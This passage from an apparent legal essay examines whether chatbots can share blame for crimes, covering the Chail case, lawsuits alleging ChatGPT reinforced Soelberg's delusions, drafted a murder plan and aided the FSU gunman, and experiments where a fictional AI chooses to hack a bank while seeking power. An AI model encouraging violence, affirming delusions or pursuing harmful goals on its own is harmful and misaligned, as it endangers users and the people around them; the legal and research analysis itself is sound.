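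Three psychiatrists gave evidence, and two of them thought the chatbot's encouragement might have influenced Chail. Dr Brown, who was treating him, said a man so lonely, depressed and suicidal would have been particularly vulnerable to it. Professor Blackwood, whom the prosecution had instructed, thought the chatbot may have reinforced Chail's intentions. But he also thought Chail knew he was talking to an AI and was fully responsible. Krook writes that the judge found the encouragement to be part of the reason for the crime, but the sentencing remarks contain no such finding. Krook also places the arrest at Buckingham Palace, though it happened at Windsor Castle.

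The legal argument was mainly about Chail's mental illness. Hilliard accepted that by Christmas Day Chail had become psychotic and believed that he could communicate through the chatbot with an angel whom he would join after death. But Hilliard still considered Chail's responsibility significant, because Chail had thought of killing the Queen before he became ill. He reduced the sentence for each offence by about a sixth for mental disorder and made no separate reduction for the chatbot's encouragement. Chail received nine years' custody, to begin in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, with a further five years on licence.

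Chail had pleaded guilty, so nobody argued that he was Sarai's instrument. A human friend who had sent the same messages to encourage him might well have been an accomplice, but Chail would still have been the principal. Krook cites *R v Giannetto* (1997) for the rule that a reply as slight as "oh goody" to someone's murder plan can be enough to make the speaker an accomplice. The messages also show no sign of superior reasoning. Sarai agreed with Chail, reassured him and professed love, all of which an ordinary person could have done.

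### The killing of Suzanne Adams

Fortune (2025) reports that, according to police, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, beat and strangled his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, in early August 2025 and then killed himself. ChatGPT's role in the deaths is alleged.

Adams's estate sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its business partner Microsoft in a San Francisco state court that December. The estate alleges that the chatbot intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother. Later that month, Soelberg's own estate filed a separate case in federal court. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes both complaints. Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of Soelberg's delusional thinking and turned it into a world of conspiracies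 with him as a warrior at its centre. Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT told him that he wasn't crazy and that he had computer chips in his brain, and that it convinced him his mother was trying to kill him.

Both estates accuse OpenAI of designing a defective product and failing to warn of its dangers, and neither has to prove that Soelberg was an innocent agent. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that plaintiffs in such cases are applying established civil claims, including negligence and product liability, to a new kind of harm. Civil courts can hold a company partly responsible for a death without deciding that the killer bears no responsibility. Since Soelberg is dead, no criminal court will decide whether he was guilty.

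The estates need both Soelberg's alleged illness and the chatbot's alleged influence, so the two are hard to separate. The illness helps explain why OpenAI should have seen the danger, and the influence connects the company to the deaths. Soelberg's estate says in its complaint that he was "more than ready to believe" in the delusional world, which fits a vulnerable man better than a competent adult overpowered by argument. If he had survived, his lawyers would probably have relied on insanity, or on his belief that his mother was about to kill him. The Kansas labourer who supposedly shot a witness under hypnosis went free on the second ground. Neither defence would have required a court to compare Soelberg's abilities with ChatGPT's.

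The courts have so far ruled mainly on procedure. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death cases against OpenAI in California and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Adams case appears in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). On 13 April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause the case brought by Soelberg's estate. The state case centres on the killing and the federal one on the suicide, according to Daily Journal (2026). Seeborg reasoned that ChatGPT might have caused only one of the deaths, and that OpenAI might have known about only one of the risks. He didn't decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death. At the end of the year, the families in San Francisco were still learning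 whether the law can hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

### Newer lawsuits over violence

A lawsuit from November 2026 also involves delusion. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the suit alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's false belief that her husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing if they divorced. ChatGPT then allegedly drew up a "personalized plan" for murdering him and getting away with it. If this is true, feeding the delusion could affect how responsible the woman was, but supplying the plan was ordinary help with a crime and doesn't excuse her.

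In April 2026 a woman asked a San Francisco court to keep her ex-boyfriend off ChatGPT, saying he would use it to plan threats and violence against her. He had recently left a mental health facility. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. Judge Kahn kept it blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over his chat logs. The judge was protecting the woman from a possible danger and did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused anything.

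A lawsuit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University is closer to the ordinary law of accomplices. A widow says that ChatGPT encouraged the attack that killed her husband and helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The widow replied in October that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A human friend who knowingly gave the gunman such encouragement and help would be an accomplice, and the gunman would still be a murderer.

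Some plaintiffs have made progress by treating chatbots as products. The Tech Justice Law Project, which sides with the plaintiffs, says that a 2025 ruling against Character.AI subjected the company's chatbot to product liability law. That case concerned a teenager who died by suicide, so it is weak evidence about competent adults. But the approach could work for an adult's family too, because a court can decide whether a product was dangerously designed without deciding whether the user's last act was free. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that many of the states' accusations echo earlier ones against Meta. A win for the states wouldn't settle whether any particular user was guilty of a crime.

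### Do people still blame the human?

Judges often say that legal causation rests on common sense, as Hart and Honoré argued. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested people's common-sense judgments about crimes to which a human and an AI system both contribute. In five online experiments, British and American participants read a story in which a man called Henry Brown and a powerful AI system were both involved in the hacking of hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated how far each party had caused the losses and how much blame it deserved, on separate scales from 0 to 100. The two parties' ratings didn't have to add up to 100, so a participant could blame both fully.

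In the first experiment, Henry asks the AI to make money quickly, and it decides to hack the bank. The 50 participants rated the AI's causal role at about 80 on average and Henry's at about 42. The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. In one version Henry orders it to hack the bank, and in another he again asks only for money. In the third he just mentions that he needs funds for a political campaign, and the AI begins seeking power and chooses both the goal and the method.

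The third experiment, with 160 new participants, is the most relevant to a knowing adult because it reverses the roles. In one version, the AI tells Henry to make money by breaking into the bank's accounts, and he does. In the other, it tells him only to make money, and the hacking is his idea. The table gives the average ratings from the matching versions of both experiments.

| Instruction | Cause: instructor | Cause: hacker | Blame: instructor | Blame: hacker |
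|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry tells the AI to hack | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Henry tells the AI to make money | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI tells Henry to hack | 56 | 84 | 57 | 87 |
| The AI tells Henry to make money | 27 | 93 | 26 | 94 |

When the instruction is to hack the bank, participants see Henry as the main cause whether he gives the order or carries it out. They seem to treat the AI rather like an instrument when it obeys Henry, but not Henry when he obeys the AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants think of a human as freer than an AI to depart from instructions. They point to an earlier experiment by Cheung and colleagues (2024), in which both parties were human and participants also tended to see the one who carried out the act as its cause.

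So people still give the most weight to the human's free act, but they also count earlier influences as causes. If participants had applied Hart and Honoré's idea strictly, they would have treated the AI as mere background once Henry decided to break into the accounts. Instead they gave the AI a causal rating of 56, which fell to 27 only when Henry had thought of the crime himself. That is closer to how the law treats accomplices, who can be fully guilty alongside a principal, than to innocent agency.

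Participants also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party. When the AI had told Henry to hack the bank, they thought the losses about equally unlikely without him and without the AI, but they still rated him as the greater cause. Their ratings therefore depended on more than whether the crime would have happened anyway. Ordinary people might still blame a defendant more than the chatbot, even if she could prove that she would never have offended without it.

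When the AI chose the crime, however, participants rated it as a greater cause than Henry, almost as if it were a person whose decision came between his request and the harm. They gave it a causal rating of nearly 80 whether it chose only the method or the goal as well. The law doesn't treat the AI's decision this way, because it doesn't recognise a machine's decision as a free act.

In the fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer. When Henry ordered the hacking and the developer had ignored test results that revealed the danger, participants gave Henry a causal rating of 86, the developer 78 and the AI 54. When Henry had asked only for money and the developer had skipped proper testing, Henry's rating was 38, compared with 51 in the version without a developer. The AI's rating hardly changed. Participants seem willing to hold a company responsible for what its system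 does, which gives some support to the view that the developer should take the place of the missing principal.

The fifth experiment gives a reason not to read too much into the exact numbers. Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that plans and a tool that acts. Henry's causal rating for asking the AI to make money fell by half, to 25, although he had done nothing different. A lawyer might therefore change a jury's view of a user just by describing the software in more detail.

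None of these stories tests the relative view directly. The AI gives Henry an instruction but no arguments, and nothing suggests that he found it hard to refuse. He also finds the bank's security flaws himself, which makes him look very capable. A better test would keep the human and the crime the same and change only the persuader, from an ordinary acquaintance to a brilliant one and then to a vastly superior AI. If participants blamed the human less as the persuader's ability rose, even though the persuader told no lies and had no emotional hold over the human, common sense would be closer to the relative view than the courts are. Carro and Lagnado suggest using similar stories with child characters, which would show whether people excuse a child for being young or for being easy to lead.
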